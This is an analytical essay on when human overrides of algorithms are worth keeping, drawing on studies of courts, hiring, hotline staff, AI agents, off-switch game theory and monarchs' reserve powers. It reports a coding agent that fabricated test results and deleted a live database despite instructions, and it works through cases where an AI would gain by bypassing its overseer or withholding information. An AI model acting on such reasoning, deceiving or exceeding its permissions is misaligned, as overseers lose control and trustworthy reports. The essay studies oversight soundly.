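These judges also had unusually little information beyond what the algorithm had. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, without having spoken to the defendant or the lawyers, and the hearing usually took less than five minutes. A judge who questioned the defendant might learn something useful that the algorithm lacked, but might also be swayed by the defendant's manner. Some judges may also have pursued aims other than preventing misconduct, in which case a poor result would partly reflect different priorities. Angelova and colleagues found similar results for different kinds of misconduct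 and different groups of defendants, which makes this explanation less likely.

The EDPS warns against assuming that a person and a machine together will do better than either alone. In this court, judges using the algorithm did worse than the algorithm would have done alone, except for a small number of skilled judges.

### What an override costs the judge

Judges often overrode the algorithm, but it still influenced them. Release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation switched from release to detain. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, which is consistent with recommendations changing the consequences judges face for their decisions. For example,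 if a released defendant commits a crime, the judge may receive less blame for having followed the software's advice than for having ignored it.

Elections provide another test of this idea. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then soon returned to normal. Misconduct hardly changed, so public scrutiny made these judges follow the algorithm more often without making their decisions noticeably more accurate. The Polish counsellors had less to fear from the public, but changing the software's result could get them into trouble with a supervisor, and they too usually accepted it.

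### Hiring managers and retail merchants

Private companies have a simpler measure of success than courts do, but they still cannot observe how the applicants they reject would have performed. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test graded applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whom they liked. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant over a higher-graded one, such as a yellow over a green. They judged the quality of hires by how long the workers stayed in the job.

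Managers who overruled the hiring test more often hired people who left sooner, even when their applicants had similar test scores. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken, not only because they knew something it had missed. The researchers found little sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in return for more productive workers, which could have been a reasonable choice.

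The study compares managers and does not identify which exceptions were wrong. A manager who made many exceptions may have made some excellent ones. She may also have worked at a branch where people left quickly for other reasons, though the researchers tried to account for such differences. The study still provides fairly good evidence that the firms would probably have kept their workers longer if managers had used less discretion.

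An experiment can deal with this more directly by allowing overrides in some cases but not in others and comparing the results. Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha ran one at a car parts retailer, described in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020). The retailer let its merchants override a data-driven tool because they might have information that the tool lacked. Kesavan and Kushwaha found that the overrides reduced profitability by nearly 6% on average, though they raised it for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for established ones. This makes sense if the tool relied on past sales, since it would have had less data on newer products.

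Both results suggest that companies could gain by restricting overrides, but the retail experiment points to a partial restriction rather than a general ban. The merchants appear to have had useful knowledge about only some of the products for which they overrode decisions.

### When staff knew better

Staff on the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the software miscalculate some of the scores, and staff saw the wrong numbers. This gave researchers a set of outputs known to be wrong, which most field studies lack. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) worked out the correct scores and compared them with what the staff did.

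Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They presumably noticed that the score did not fit what the caller had told them or what they found in the family's records. A miscalculated score is wrong whatever later happens to the child, so the study could identify errors without observing outcomes. But without outcomes, it cannot show that the overrides kept children safer. It also does not show that staff caught every error.

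The evidence from parole officers in Georgia is harder to interpret. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023), a working paper, uses data on people released between 2013 and 2015. An algorithm scored each person's risk from 1 to 10 and recommended standard, high or specialised supervision. The analysis focuses on 8,352 people whose scores were near a boundary between two levels, and relies on officers having been randomly assigned. Officers chose stricter supervision than the algorithm recommended in 15% of these cases and more lenient supervision in 11%.

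Stricter overrides led to fewer new arrests within three years, while lenient ones had no significant effect. Assamidanov and Powell consider both results encouraging because the lenient overrides appeared to save staff time without increasing crime. Powell, however, works for the agency that supervises the parolees.

The result for stricter overrides may be due more to supervision than to officers' judgement. If closer supervision reduces arrests for almost anyone, an officer who picked people at random for stricter treatment would also appear to succeed. Showing that officers chose well would require evidence that the people they picked benefited more than others with the same score would have. The lack of a significant effect from lenient overrides does not rule out a small increase in reoffending.

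White people made up 43% of those for whom officers followed the algorithm but only 35% of those who received a stricter override. People in the second group had also served longer in prison and had more arrests for violence, so these figures do not establish bias. But an agency that looked only at the fall in arrests would not notice that bias was possible.

### AI agents and approval fatigue

An AI agent that writes code or manages files may ask its user for permission many times in one session, before it runs a command or changes a document. This formally puts a human in the loop at every important step, but users often come to approve requests without paying close attention, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls "approval fatigue".

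If harmful requests are as rare as wrong claims at the benefits agency, the user gets just as little reward for checking. She is also overseeing an agent that works for her, so each refusal delays a task she wants finished. A Polish counsellor could reject a profile without delaying anything she needed herself.

The requests can be hard to judge as well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that a single step may make sense only in light of a long plan, and that an agent's account of its reasoning may not match what drove its actions. A user who reads every request carefully could still approve a bad one. The paper also warns of a feedback loop when developers train later systems on people's responses. If a user carelessly approves a harmful step, the training data may record it as acceptable.

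Experienced users seem to deal with this by dropping the individual approvals. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic published data on its coding agent, Claude Code, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*. New users let the agent run with automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving each action (being "in the loop") to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (being "on the loop").

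This could be a sensible change if people learn where an agent tends to go wrong and save their attention for those moments. But some of the increase in interruptions would happen anyway, because users who have turned off step-by-step approvals can no longer stop a mistake by refusing permission and have to interrupt instead. People also interrupt to add information they forgot to give. And those who kept using the agent long enough to become experienced may have trusted it more from the start.

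The figures count interventions, so, like the Polish ones, they do not show how many harmful steps users missed. Measuring this would require something like the Allegheny fault, with actions known to be wrong and a record of who stopped them. The timing would also matter, because stopping the agent after it has deleted a file may be too late.

### Do oversight rules protect flawed systems?

Many governments treat a human override as a condition for using algorithms. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world that call for human oversight. Twenty prohibit or restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Others go further, such as Canadian rules that require a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems.

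Green argues that policies requiring human oversight of algorithms have two flaws. First, most research suggests that people cannot reliably provide the oversight required. As a result, an agency can adopt a faulty or unjust algorithm and satisfy the rule by assigning an official to oversee it, even though the official corrects little. Second, the policy is then worse than having no such rule, because it reassures the public and reduces scrutiny of the algorithm itself.

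Poland fits this argument well. The government introduced profiling as an advisory tool and left the final say with staff, who changed less than 1% of the results of a badly designed algorithm. It is less clear that the override helped the system survive. Campaigners and the data protection authority objected to profiling before it started, so the counsellor's presence did not reassure everyone. To show that the override helped, we would need evidence that without it the ministry could not have introduced profiling, or critics would have stopped profiling sooner.

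The bail study supports Green's claim about people's abilities but fits the rest of the argument poorly. Most judges were bad at overriding, but the algorithm was more accurate than they were, so their discretion was not hiding a tool's inaccuracy. Removing it would probably have reduced misconduct. Green could fairly reply that an accurate algorithm may still treat people unfairly or ignore circumstances that ought to count. In that court, though, the judges who beat the algorithm were both fairer and more accurate than it was, and the other judges said they gave more weight to race.

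Allegheny County is the clearest counterexample, because hotline staff there did part of what oversight policies require. But the scores they resisted were wrong in particular cases, and someone with other information about the family could recognise the error. If the formula had slightly overstated the danger in every poor family, no single score would have looked odd. Green is largely concerned with systematic faults like this, and neither the hotline staff nor the Polish counsellors provide evidence that overriding individual cases can correct them.

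Green's view that people cannot oversee algorithms is therefore too sweeping as a general rule, but it is a reasonable starting assumption for any particular office. An agency that wants to rely on its officials' overrides should have evidence that those officials improve decisions, and few agencies can collect it. The bail researchers needed thousands of cases, near-random assignment and a legal definition of success, and they still could not say with confidence which judges should keep the power to override.

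## When is a rarely used override worth having?

An override is worth having if the harm it prevents exceeds the harm from mistaken overrides by enough to justify keeping someone able to use it. When a system seldom errs, a power to change single decisions can easily fail this test, because the overseer has far more right decisions to spoil than wrong ones to correct. A power to stop the whole system usually does better on this test.

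### The value of a case override

Compared with letting every automated decision stand, a case override has an average value per decision of

*V* = *e* · *s* · *L* − (1 − *e*) · *f* · *C* − *k*.

The first term, the gain from correct overrides, is the error rate *e* times the catch rate *s* times the loss *L* that correcting an error avoids. The second term, the harm from wrong overrides, is the share of decisions that were correct times the false-override rate *f* times the loss *C* that overriding a correct decision causes. The upkeep *k* is what the agency spends per decision on the overseer's time and training.

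The hypothetical benefits agency decides 100,000 claims a year and gets 100 wrong. Suppose its officials correct 80% of the errors, which is generous given the experiments on automation bias, and mistakenly change 5% of the correct decisions. They would make 80 correct overrides and 4,995 wrong ones, so only 1.6% of their overrides would be correct. The power would be worth having only if *L* were more than about 62 times *C*, even before counting upkeep.

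*L* is probably not that large in a benefits office, because a wrongly refused claimant loses the same money whether the official or the software made the error. If the two losses are equal, the officials do more harm than good, since they remove 80 errors and add 4,995.

The result depends heavily on the rates, as the table shows for 100,000 decisions.

| Error rate | Catch rate | False-override rate | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Share of overrides that are right | Before upkeep, *L* must exceed |
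|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80% | 5% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% | 62 × *C* |
| 0.1% | 40% | 5% | 40 | 4,995 | 0.8% | 125 × *C* |
| 0.1% | 80% | 0.5% | 80 | about 500 | 14% | 6.2 × *C* |
| 0.1% | 80% | 0.1% | 80 | about 100 | 44% | 1.2 × *C* |
| 5% | 80% | 5% | 4,000 | 4,750 | 46% | 1.2 × *C* |

Halving the catch rate doubles the required ratio. Cutting the false-override rate to a tenth divides the ratio by ten, and there is usually more room to improve that rate, since the catch rate in the first row could rise by only a quarter. In the last row, the same officials oversee much worse software, and their power to override it is close to worthwhile. Case overrides are therefore most worthwhile on systems that a deployer following the EDPS's advice would not run.

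The cost of review matters even if officials never overturn a correct decision. If reviewing a claim costs the agency €2, it spends €200,000 a year to correct 80 errors, or €2,500 each. Individual officials face a similar trade-off. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can either accept an AI's answer or work out her own, and shows that she may rationally accept it even when she is more accurate than the AI, because the small gain in accuracy is not worth her effort. If officials bear the effort of checking while the agency gets the benefit, the agency should expect them to catch many fewer errors than they could.

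*L* also depends on what would happen without the override. If a wrongly refused claimant would win an appeal in three months, the override saves three months of hardship and the cost of the appeal, not the whole benefit. If nobody would appeal, the override may be the only way to correct the error.

### How sure should the overseer be?

For a single decision, the official needs to know only how likely it is to be wrong. If that chance is *p*, overriding avoids an expected loss of *p* · *L* and risks one of (1 − *p*) · *C*. She should therefore override when

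*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If the two losses are equal, she should override only when the decision is more likely wrong than right. If *L* is nine times *C*, a 10% chance of error is enough.

Doctors have long used a version of this rule. *The threshold model revisited* explains Pauker and Kassirer's model, in which a doctor treats a patient once the probability of disease passes the point at which treating and not treating have equal expected value. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before they start chemotherapy for a suspicious patch on a lung.

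An official can easily overestimate *p*, because she tends to forget how rarely the software errs. In the table's first row she objects to 80% of wrong decisions and 5% of right ones, so an objection is 16 times more likely when the decision is wrong. Her objection still raises the chance of error only from 0.1% to about 1.6%. Acting on it is justified only if *L* is at least about 62 times *C*, which is the same break-even ratio as before.

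Both rates depend partly on how readily the official acts. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses signal detection theory to distinguish between a person's ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones and their willingness to flag an output as wrong. Urging officials to be more suspicious changes only their willingness, whereas better information or training can improve both rates at once.

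Suppose the agency tells officials to override only errors they can demonstrate, such as a misplaced comma in an income figure. Their catch rate might fall to 30% and their false-override rate to 0.01%, which gives 30 right overrides and about ten wrong ones. Before counting upkeep, the power would be worth having if *L* were more than a third of *C*. Letting officials also act on hunches would catch 50 more errors but cause 4,985 more false overrides, so it would be worthwhile only if *L* were more than about 100 times *C*.

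Another option is to make *C* small. If an official's objection sends a claim to a colleague instead of changing the result, a mistaken objection only delays the claim. The agency would have to pay for about 5,000 extra reviews a year, and the colleague would have to judge the claim independently rather than defer to the first official, as that official might have deferred to the software.

### Why a system stop is different

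An official who reviews one claim has evidence from only that claim. Someone deciding whether to stop the software can combine evidence from many claims, and one correct decision to stop it prevents all the errors that would have followed.

Suppose a faulty update raises the software's error rate from 0.1% to 5%. The agency decides about 450 claims each working day, so it now makes 22 or 23 errors a day, and in a week it makes as many as it normally would in a year. Each of its ten officials sees about two wrongly decided claims a day. Some will notice the errors, but each may treat them as bad luck.

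An auditor who pooled the evidence would find the fault quickly. Every day she checks 100 random claims and raises an alarm if at least two are wrong. When a share *p* of decisions is wrong, the chance of an alarm is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ − 100 · *p* · (1 − *p*)⁹⁹,

where the two subtracted terms are the chances of finding no errors and exactly one. With the faulty update, the alarm goes off on about 96% of days. When the software works normally it goes off on about 0.5% of days, or roughly once a year. If faulty updates also occur about once a year, around half of all alarms will be genuine, while only 1.6% of the officials' case overrides were right.

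Stopping the software also risks less harm than leaving it on. If nobody would otherwise have noticed the fault for a month, stopping the software prevents more than 400 wrong decisions. A false alarm delays about 450 claims for each day the software is off, and the agency can check another 100 claims the same day to see whether the alarm was real. A day's delay harms most claimants much less than a wrong refusal, though the comparison would change if the agency took weeks to restart the software.

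These figures assume that the auditor recognises every error and never mistakes a right decision for a wrong one. Recognising fewer errors would only delay the alarm, although the individual errors missed would never be corrected. An auditor who recognised only 40% of errors would still raise the alarm on about 60% of the faulty days, and would have an 84% chance of doing so within two days.

The second assumption matters much more. If the auditor wrongly faulted 5% of right decisions, as the officials do, she would raise the alarm on 96% of normal days. Someone must therefore confirm each suspected error before it counts. This is feasible because there would be only about five to confirm on a normal day.

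A random audit can also miss a fault that affects few people. If an update wrongly refused everyone in a group that makes up 0.1% of claimants, the overall error rate would rise only from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the alarm would go off on fewer than 2% of days. To detect the fault, the agency would have to sample that group separately, which it can do only if someone suspects the problem. An official who happened to see three such refusals in a month might be the first to suspect it, which is a reason to let officials report patterns even if they aren't allowed to change decisions.

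Evidence from medicine also favours looking for faults across many cases rather than one at a time. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* reports an experiment suggesting that physicians may struggle to notice when a diagnostic AI malfunctions. Requiring them to make their own assessment did not help. Hospitals and developers may be better placed to find such faults, because they can monitor many cases at once and do not have a patient waiting.

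### When one error makes another more likely

When an AI agent works on one task for hours, one mistake can lead to others by entering the information the agent uses for its next step. For example, a coding agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file and then misread the result of that edit. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) use this dependence between errors to decide when a person should take over and when the agent should work alone again.

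In the model, the agent has a baseline error rate, and each error raises that rate for a while before the effect fades, somewhat like aftershocks following an earthquake. A supervisor who has just seen an error should therefore expect more and may be justified in taking over, even though the same agent with a clean record would be better left alone. In the threshold rule, the first error raises *p* for the steps that follow.

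Yan and colleagues tested whether past errors help predict later ones by fitting models to records of coding agents at work, with and without the history of errors. The models with history did better on 78 held-out sessions, but those sessions contained only 52 errors. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, partly because the error labels were provisional. A second dataset of 950 agent runs gave a similar result.

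Errors might also cluster because some tasks are harder than others, without one error causing the next. The supervisor has reason to take over in either case, but she can stop errors from spreading only if one error leads to another. In simulations by Yan and colleagues, switching between human and AI control worked better than using either alone. That result depends on their assumption that checking reduces the spread of errors. They also assume that the supervisor sees errors promptly. If she finds out late, more errors accumulate before she acts, which may make continuous supervision more valuable than waiting for a warning.

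They cite a case with warning signs. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit fabricated data and test results, then deleted a live database despite repeated instructions restricting changes. Someone who had suspended the agent after the fabrications would have lost a little work but kept the database.

### What overruling does to a subordinate

People often behave differently when someone can overrule them, but we have so far assumed that the decision-maker behaves the same either way. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate has less reason to look for good projects if his boss can overrule him.

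The subordinate gains *b* if his own favourite project goes ahead. This happens if he is informed and the boss is not, so his effort can win him the full *b* only with probability 1 − *E*, where *E* is the chance that the boss is informed. He therefore increases his effort until

(1 − *E*) · *b* = the cost of a little more effort.

The more often the boss is informed, the less her subordinate gains by trying to find a good project. Suppose he would find one 90% of the time if she never looked, but only 45% of the time if she were informed half the time. Suppose also that his favourite is worth 80% as much to her as her own. If she never looks, she can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the value of her best project. If she is informed half the time, she can expect 50% from her own choices and 0.5 × 0.45 × 0.8 = 18% from his. The total is 68%, so she gets less than if she had never looked, despite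 doing more work.

A boss might promise not to interfere, but once she is informed she will want to break the promise. Aghion and Tirole describe several ways around this. A boss with too many subordinates cannot look into everything, so each knows that she will usually accept his proposal. A boss who deals with many subordinates over time can build a reputation for intervening only in important matters. A boss can also let a subordinate act without approval and keep the power to reverse his decisions afterwards. If a reversal does more damage than a small mistake but less than a large one, she will reverse only large mistakes, and he can rely on that.

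This last arrangement is a reserve power, and it works partly because it is hard to use. If it were easier to use, it would tempt her to intervene more often and discourage him more.

Close supervision does not always discourage effort. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with cases such as tax evasion or embezzlement, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong and more checking makes people behave better. Supervision discourages initiative when a subordinate has to find out what would be best and fears that the boss will ignore what he finds.

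### What corresponds to initiative in software?

A program that applies fixed rules has no initiative for overrides to reduce, but overrides may make its developer less likely to improve it. If officials quietly correct the program's mistakes, the developer receives fewer complaints and has less reason to repair it. The developer could also have less reason to repair it if they expect officials to ignore even a better version. Requiring officials to report each correction to the developer would address the first problem but not the second.

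The officials themselves may be the closest match to Aghion and Tirole's subordinate. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), Athey and colleagues (2020) show that giving an AI the formal right to decide can reduce workers' incentive to gather useful information. If the AI usually decides, they "fall asleep at the wheel". Even when the AI predicts better, an organisation may therefore do better to leave the decision with a person or to invest less in the AI's reliability.

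Having an override gives officials a reason to investigate. The value formula leaves out this benefit because it treats the catch rate as fixed. The benefit is small when the override is almost never used, because an official who knows she will change one decision in a thousand has nearly as little reason to investigate as one who can change none. This argument for keeping an override is strongest where people can find out things the AI cannot, and where what they find regularly changes the result.

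An AI agent that predicts how people will react could resemble the subordinate more directly. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) suggests that such an agent's behaviour might depend on its estimate of what its overseer knows and on how often she has intervened before. A human subordinate who expects the boss to overrule him may keep information to himself, and an agent could learn to do the same if sharing it tended to lead to intervention. The paper calls this part of its argument speculative, because nobody knew how such systems would develop.

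### Would an AI leave its off switch alone?

If an AI agent can disable its own off switch, we need to know when it would have reason to leave the switch working. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with a game between a human and a robot. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

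Suppose the robot is an agent at the benefits agency that proposes to delete a batch of apparently duplicate records. Deleting them is worth 10 if they are duplicates and −20 if they are not, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent estimates a 70% chance that they are duplicates, acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. The agent does better by waiting for an official who always judges correctly, which is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, because she blocks the deletion only if the records are not duplicates.

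Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general. If the human always chooses correctly, the robot never gains by disabling the switch, and it strictly gains by waiting if it thinks the action might be either good or bad. The human's choice gives the robot information about what she wants, and free information cannot make a sensible decision-maker worse off.

The result changes if the official makes mistakes. Suppose she judges correctly 80% of the time, whether the deletion is good or bad.

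| Agent's confidence that deletion is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect official | Value of waiting for an official who is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 4.4 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 7.4 |

At 70% confidence, the agent still gains by waiting for the official. At 95%, it would do better to bypass her, because the harm from the good deletions she blocked would outweigh the benefit of stopping the few bad ones. It would then wait only for an official who was right more than about 90% of the time.

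This is the earlier value formula without upkeep. The agent's chance of being wrong is *e*, the official's chance of blocking a bad deletion is *s*, and her chance of blocking a good one is *f*. With *L* = 20 and *C* = 10, her override is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × 20 − 0.95 × 0.2 × 10 = −1.1, which equals the difference in value between waiting and acting at 95% confidence. An agent that shares our goals and knows all the rates has reason to accept an override exactly when it is worth having.

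Sometimes an agent should bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. The danger is that the agent may be overconfident. If the agency's agent reports 95% confidence when 70% would be justified, it will bypass an official whose judgement it needed. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise find that an agent needs some uncertainty to defer to a fallible human. But designers cannot just make the agent as uncertain as possible, because an agent that has no idea what people want is of little use.

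The game also assumes that the human knows everything that matters. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one example, an AI has code for deleting files. Only the AI knows whether the code suits an old or a new operating system, and only the human knows which system she has. All four combinations are equally likely.

| Human's system | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
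|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for approval, a human with the old system should refuse, because she cannot tell whether running the code would yield +3 or −5, and the average is −1. A human with the new system should allow it. With these choices, the expected payoff across both systems is 1. If the AI instead runs code for the old system immediately and asks only about code for the new one, the expected payoff rises to 1.75. A helpful AI can therefore have reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human.

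The AI could also tell her which code it has. She would then allow the two good combinations and refuse the two bad ones, for a payoff of 2. Garber and colleagues show that if one side can pass on everything it knows, the other can make all the decisions. But giving the human more information, without giving her all of it, can make it optimal for the AI to defer less.

These models show when an AI that shared our goals would accept an override, but not how to build such an AI. An AI with other goals could have reason to disable its off switch no matter how good its overseer was. The models also assume that asking the human has no downside, which approval fatigue makes doubtful.

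### When the power is worth keeping

Grave or irreversible harm favours an override because *L* is large and no appeal can undo the harm. The usual example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet air defence officer who in 1983 received an alert of five incoming American missiles. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Justifying Human Involvement in the AI Decision-Making Loop* recounts that he judged a real attack unlikely, partly because the alert showed so few missiles. The system had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missile launches.

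The size of the possible catastrophe is only part of the explanation, because ignoring a real attack would also have been terrible, although retaliation could not have stopped missiles already in flight. Nuclear attacks are also extremely rare, so even a good warning system will produce mostly false alarms. The same is true of warnings about less dramatic rare events. If one claim in 1,000 is fraudulent and a detector wrongly flags one honest claim in 200, about five of every six flags will be wrong. A power to override those flags could be well worth having, even if a power to override every decision is not.

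MIT Sloan Management Review warns against concluding too much from a "sample size of one". People remember the officer who doubted a false alarm, but nobody counts the times the warning system correctly raised no alarm. In a contrasting case, the crew of the USS Vincennes was wrong to distrust its combat system.

Petrov also had a reason for doubt that did not come from the system. Such independent information helps an overseer tell wrong decisions from right ones. The hotline staff in Allegheny County had it, and most of the bail judges had little. An agency that wants useful overrides might therefore do better to let officials telephone claimants than to give officials more time with the file the software has already processed.

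The overseer also needs time to act. If a system does its damage in seconds, a person can almost never stop it. She can still set limits in advance at which the system halts automatically, and decide whether to restart it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that the available intervention must be effective. Stopping the benefits software does not recover money it has already paid out.

### The case for having no override

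Under the value formula, it is better to give nobody a case override when errors are rare and do little harm, and people are not much better than the software at recognising them. For example, no official needs to review the choices of a spam filter that occasionally hides a newsletter, because the recipient can look in the spam folder.

Palmer (2026), in *The red flag for AI?*, makes a broader case against having people review decisions before they take effect. He compares such review to a British law of 1865 that required a man with a red flag to walk 60 yards ahead of every self-propelled vehicle. The flag-bearer gave some protection but reduced the vehicle to walking pace. Palmer would rather test systems before use, monitor them in operation and install circuit breakers to halt any system that misbehaves. He also suggests that a different AI model could review decisions without the delay.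 That would help only if the two models made different mistakes, which a deployer would have to test.

An override can also do harm merely by existing, if it creates the false reassurance that Green attributes to oversight rules. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* raises the same concern and notes that no general assessment of overseers' reliability is available. A manager who believes that officials catch 80% of errors may approve software that she would otherwise have sent back. If they catch only 10%, claimants could be worse off than if the agency had openly gone without an override and tested the software more thoroughly.

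These arguments are strongest against case overrides that officials use routinely. Even Palmer would keep a person who can hear the individual and change the outcome in a small class of serious decisions, and his circuit breakers are a kind of system stop. An agency could do without a stop as well only if it were confident that its error rate would stay low. Even good evidence that the rate is 0.1% today does not cover the next update, a change in the law or a kind of claimant new to the software. If any of these raised the rate to 5%, an agency without a stop would keep making more than 100 wrong decisions a week until someone found another way to switch the software off.

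## What do the unused powers of heads of state show?

Monarchs, and the governors-general who represent them in countries such as Canada and Australia, hold legal powers that they rarely use. No British monarch has refused royal assent, the approval that turns a bill into law, since 1708. Reserve powers therefore have a much longer record in constitutional history than in automated systems, and that record suggests that a power can influence people for decades without anyone using it. The record is a poorer guide to whether such powers are worth keeping, because their influence is often hidden and the few open uses are unusual cases.

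### Law and convention

A head of state can have a legal right to do something and also a duty not to do it. The duty comes from a constitutional convention, a rule that politicians and officials treat as binding although no court will enforce it. In Britain, a bill cannot become law without royal assent, but by convention the monarch gives it, at least when ministers want the bill.

*Constitutional Functions of the Monarchy*, by Hazell, Krunke and colleagues, compares eight European monarchies, all of which except Sweden leave the monarch important powers on paper. Luc Heuschling, who wrote the account of Luxembourg, describes one set of rules that grants the crown a long list of powers and a contradictory set that removes most of the monarch's freedom to decide how to use them. A common requirement is the countersignature, which makes a royal order valid only if a minister also signs it.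 This stops a monarch from acting alone but does little about one who refuses to act, because a minister cannot supply the missing royal signature.

Long disuse can leave the convention unclear. Sir Ivor Jennings, a British constitutional lawyer, proposed identifying conventions by asking what the precedents were, whether the people involved believed that a rule bound them, and whether there was a good reason for the rule. Three centuries of automatic assent are consistent with either a rule that the monarch never refuses or a rule that the monarch refuses only when ministers advise it. Queen Anne's refusal in 1708 fits the second rule, because her ministers had advised it.

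The difference matters when a government without a majority cannot stop a bill it opposes. In January 2019 the *Daily Telegraph* reported that the British government was considering asking the Queen to refuse assent to bills meant to frustrate Brexit. Hazell and colleagues concluded that she would have had to follow such advice. Hazell later took a different view in *Future challenges for the monarchy*, arguing that the monarch has no discretion and that assent only certifies that parliament has passed a bill properly. Nobody had refused assent in the meantime, so no new case had settled the question.

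### Influence without use

In the 1930s the political scientist Carl Friedrich described the "rule of anticipated reactions". People who depend on someone's approval work out what that person will accept and adjust their plans in advance. The person with the power may never have to refuse anything, or even say what they want.

A power to refuse assent can stop a bill without being used. According to Hazell and colleagues, the British government prepared in 1980 to advise the Queen to refuse assent to a bill from the Australian state of New South Wales, and the state government let the bill lapse to avoid a formal refusal. A list of refusals would not include this case.

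Even an unlikely refusal can have some influence if it would destroy the whole bill. Suppose a bill is worth 100 to the minister proposing it, and there is a 1% chance that the monarch will refuse it unless she removes one clause. Keeping the clause costs her an expected 1, so she gains by removing it if it is worth less than that to her. In general, she should give way when

chance of refusal × value of the bill > value of the clause.

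The holder of a power may therefore win small concessions even if they will almost certainly never use it. To win a large one, they would need to make refusal seem much more likely.

A head of state may never have refused a proposal because people adjust their proposals to avoid a refusal, because convention prevents the head of state from refusing, or because there has been nothing to object to. Drafts and letters from before a decision can help show which explanation applies.

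### When heads of state have acted

The table compares five well-known cases. Byng and Kerr were governors-general.

| Case | Trigger | Warning | Justification | Aftermath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen Anne, Britain, 1708 | A bill to arm a militia in Scotland | Her ministers knew, because they advised the refusal | Ministers feared that the militia would be disloyal during a threatened French invasion | No British monarch has refused assent since |
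| Lord Byng, Canada, 1926 | The prime minister wanted an election while facing a vote of censure | Several private conversations | The opposition leader should have a chance to govern first | The new government fell within days, and the old prime minister won the election |
| Sir John Kerr, Australia, 1975 | The upper house blocked the government's funding | None to the prime minister | A government that cannot secure funds must resign or call an election | Voters backed the replacement prime minister, and the power remains |
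| King Baudouin, Belgium, 1990 | A bill to allow some abortions | He told the prime minister that he would not sign | Conscience | Ministers approved the law in his place |
| Grand Duke Henri, Luxembourg, 2008 | A bill to legalise euthanasia | He told the government before parliament's final vote | Conscience | Parliament removed his power of assent |

Byng's decision depended on a prediction that Arthur Meighen could govern. The prime minister, Mackenzie King, had fewer seats than Meighen's Conservatives but governed with the support of smaller parties. When King asked Byng to dissolve parliament, the last election was only eight months old, and a new one would have let King escape the vote of censure. Byng had a reasonable case for asking Meighen to try to govern. But Meighen lost a vote in parliament almost at once, and Byng then granted him the election he had refused King. King could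 tell voters that a British governor-general had treated the two parties differently.

The case later helped to shape guidance for monarchs. Hazell describes a 1950 letter to *The Times* in which the King's private secretary, Sir Alan Lascelles, wrote that a monarch might refuse an election if the existing parliament could still do its job, an election would damage the economy, and the monarch could rely on finding another prime minister with a working majority for a reasonable period. Byng's choice failed the last condition, although he could not have known this for certain at the time.

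Kerr's dismissal of Gough Whitlam remains much more controversial. From October 1975 the opposition used its votes in the Senate, Australia's upper house, to delay the bills that funded the government. On 11 November Kerr dismissed Whitlam and appointed the opposition leader, Malcolm Fraser, on condition that Fraser get the funding bills passed and call an election. Kerr's defenders argue that a government without funds cannot carry on, that Whitlam had refused to call a general election, and that Kerr left the final decision to voters. Fraser won the election by a large margin.

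Critics reply that Whitlam still had the confidence of the House of Representatives, where Australian governments are formed. It voted against Fraser on the afternoon of the dismissal, and Kerr dissolved parliament anyway. The government still had money, and some opposition senators might have given way. The election result does not settle these objections, because voters were choosing a government, not ruling on Kerr's conduct.

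Kerr's failure to warn Whitlam is the hardest part of his conduct to defend, because a warning would have let Whitlam call the election that Kerr said was needed. But Whitlam, as prime minister, could ask the Queen to dismiss Kerr, and Kerr feared that a warning would prompt him to do so. Kerr therefore had a reason to hide his intentions, and warnings are least likely when each side can remove the other.

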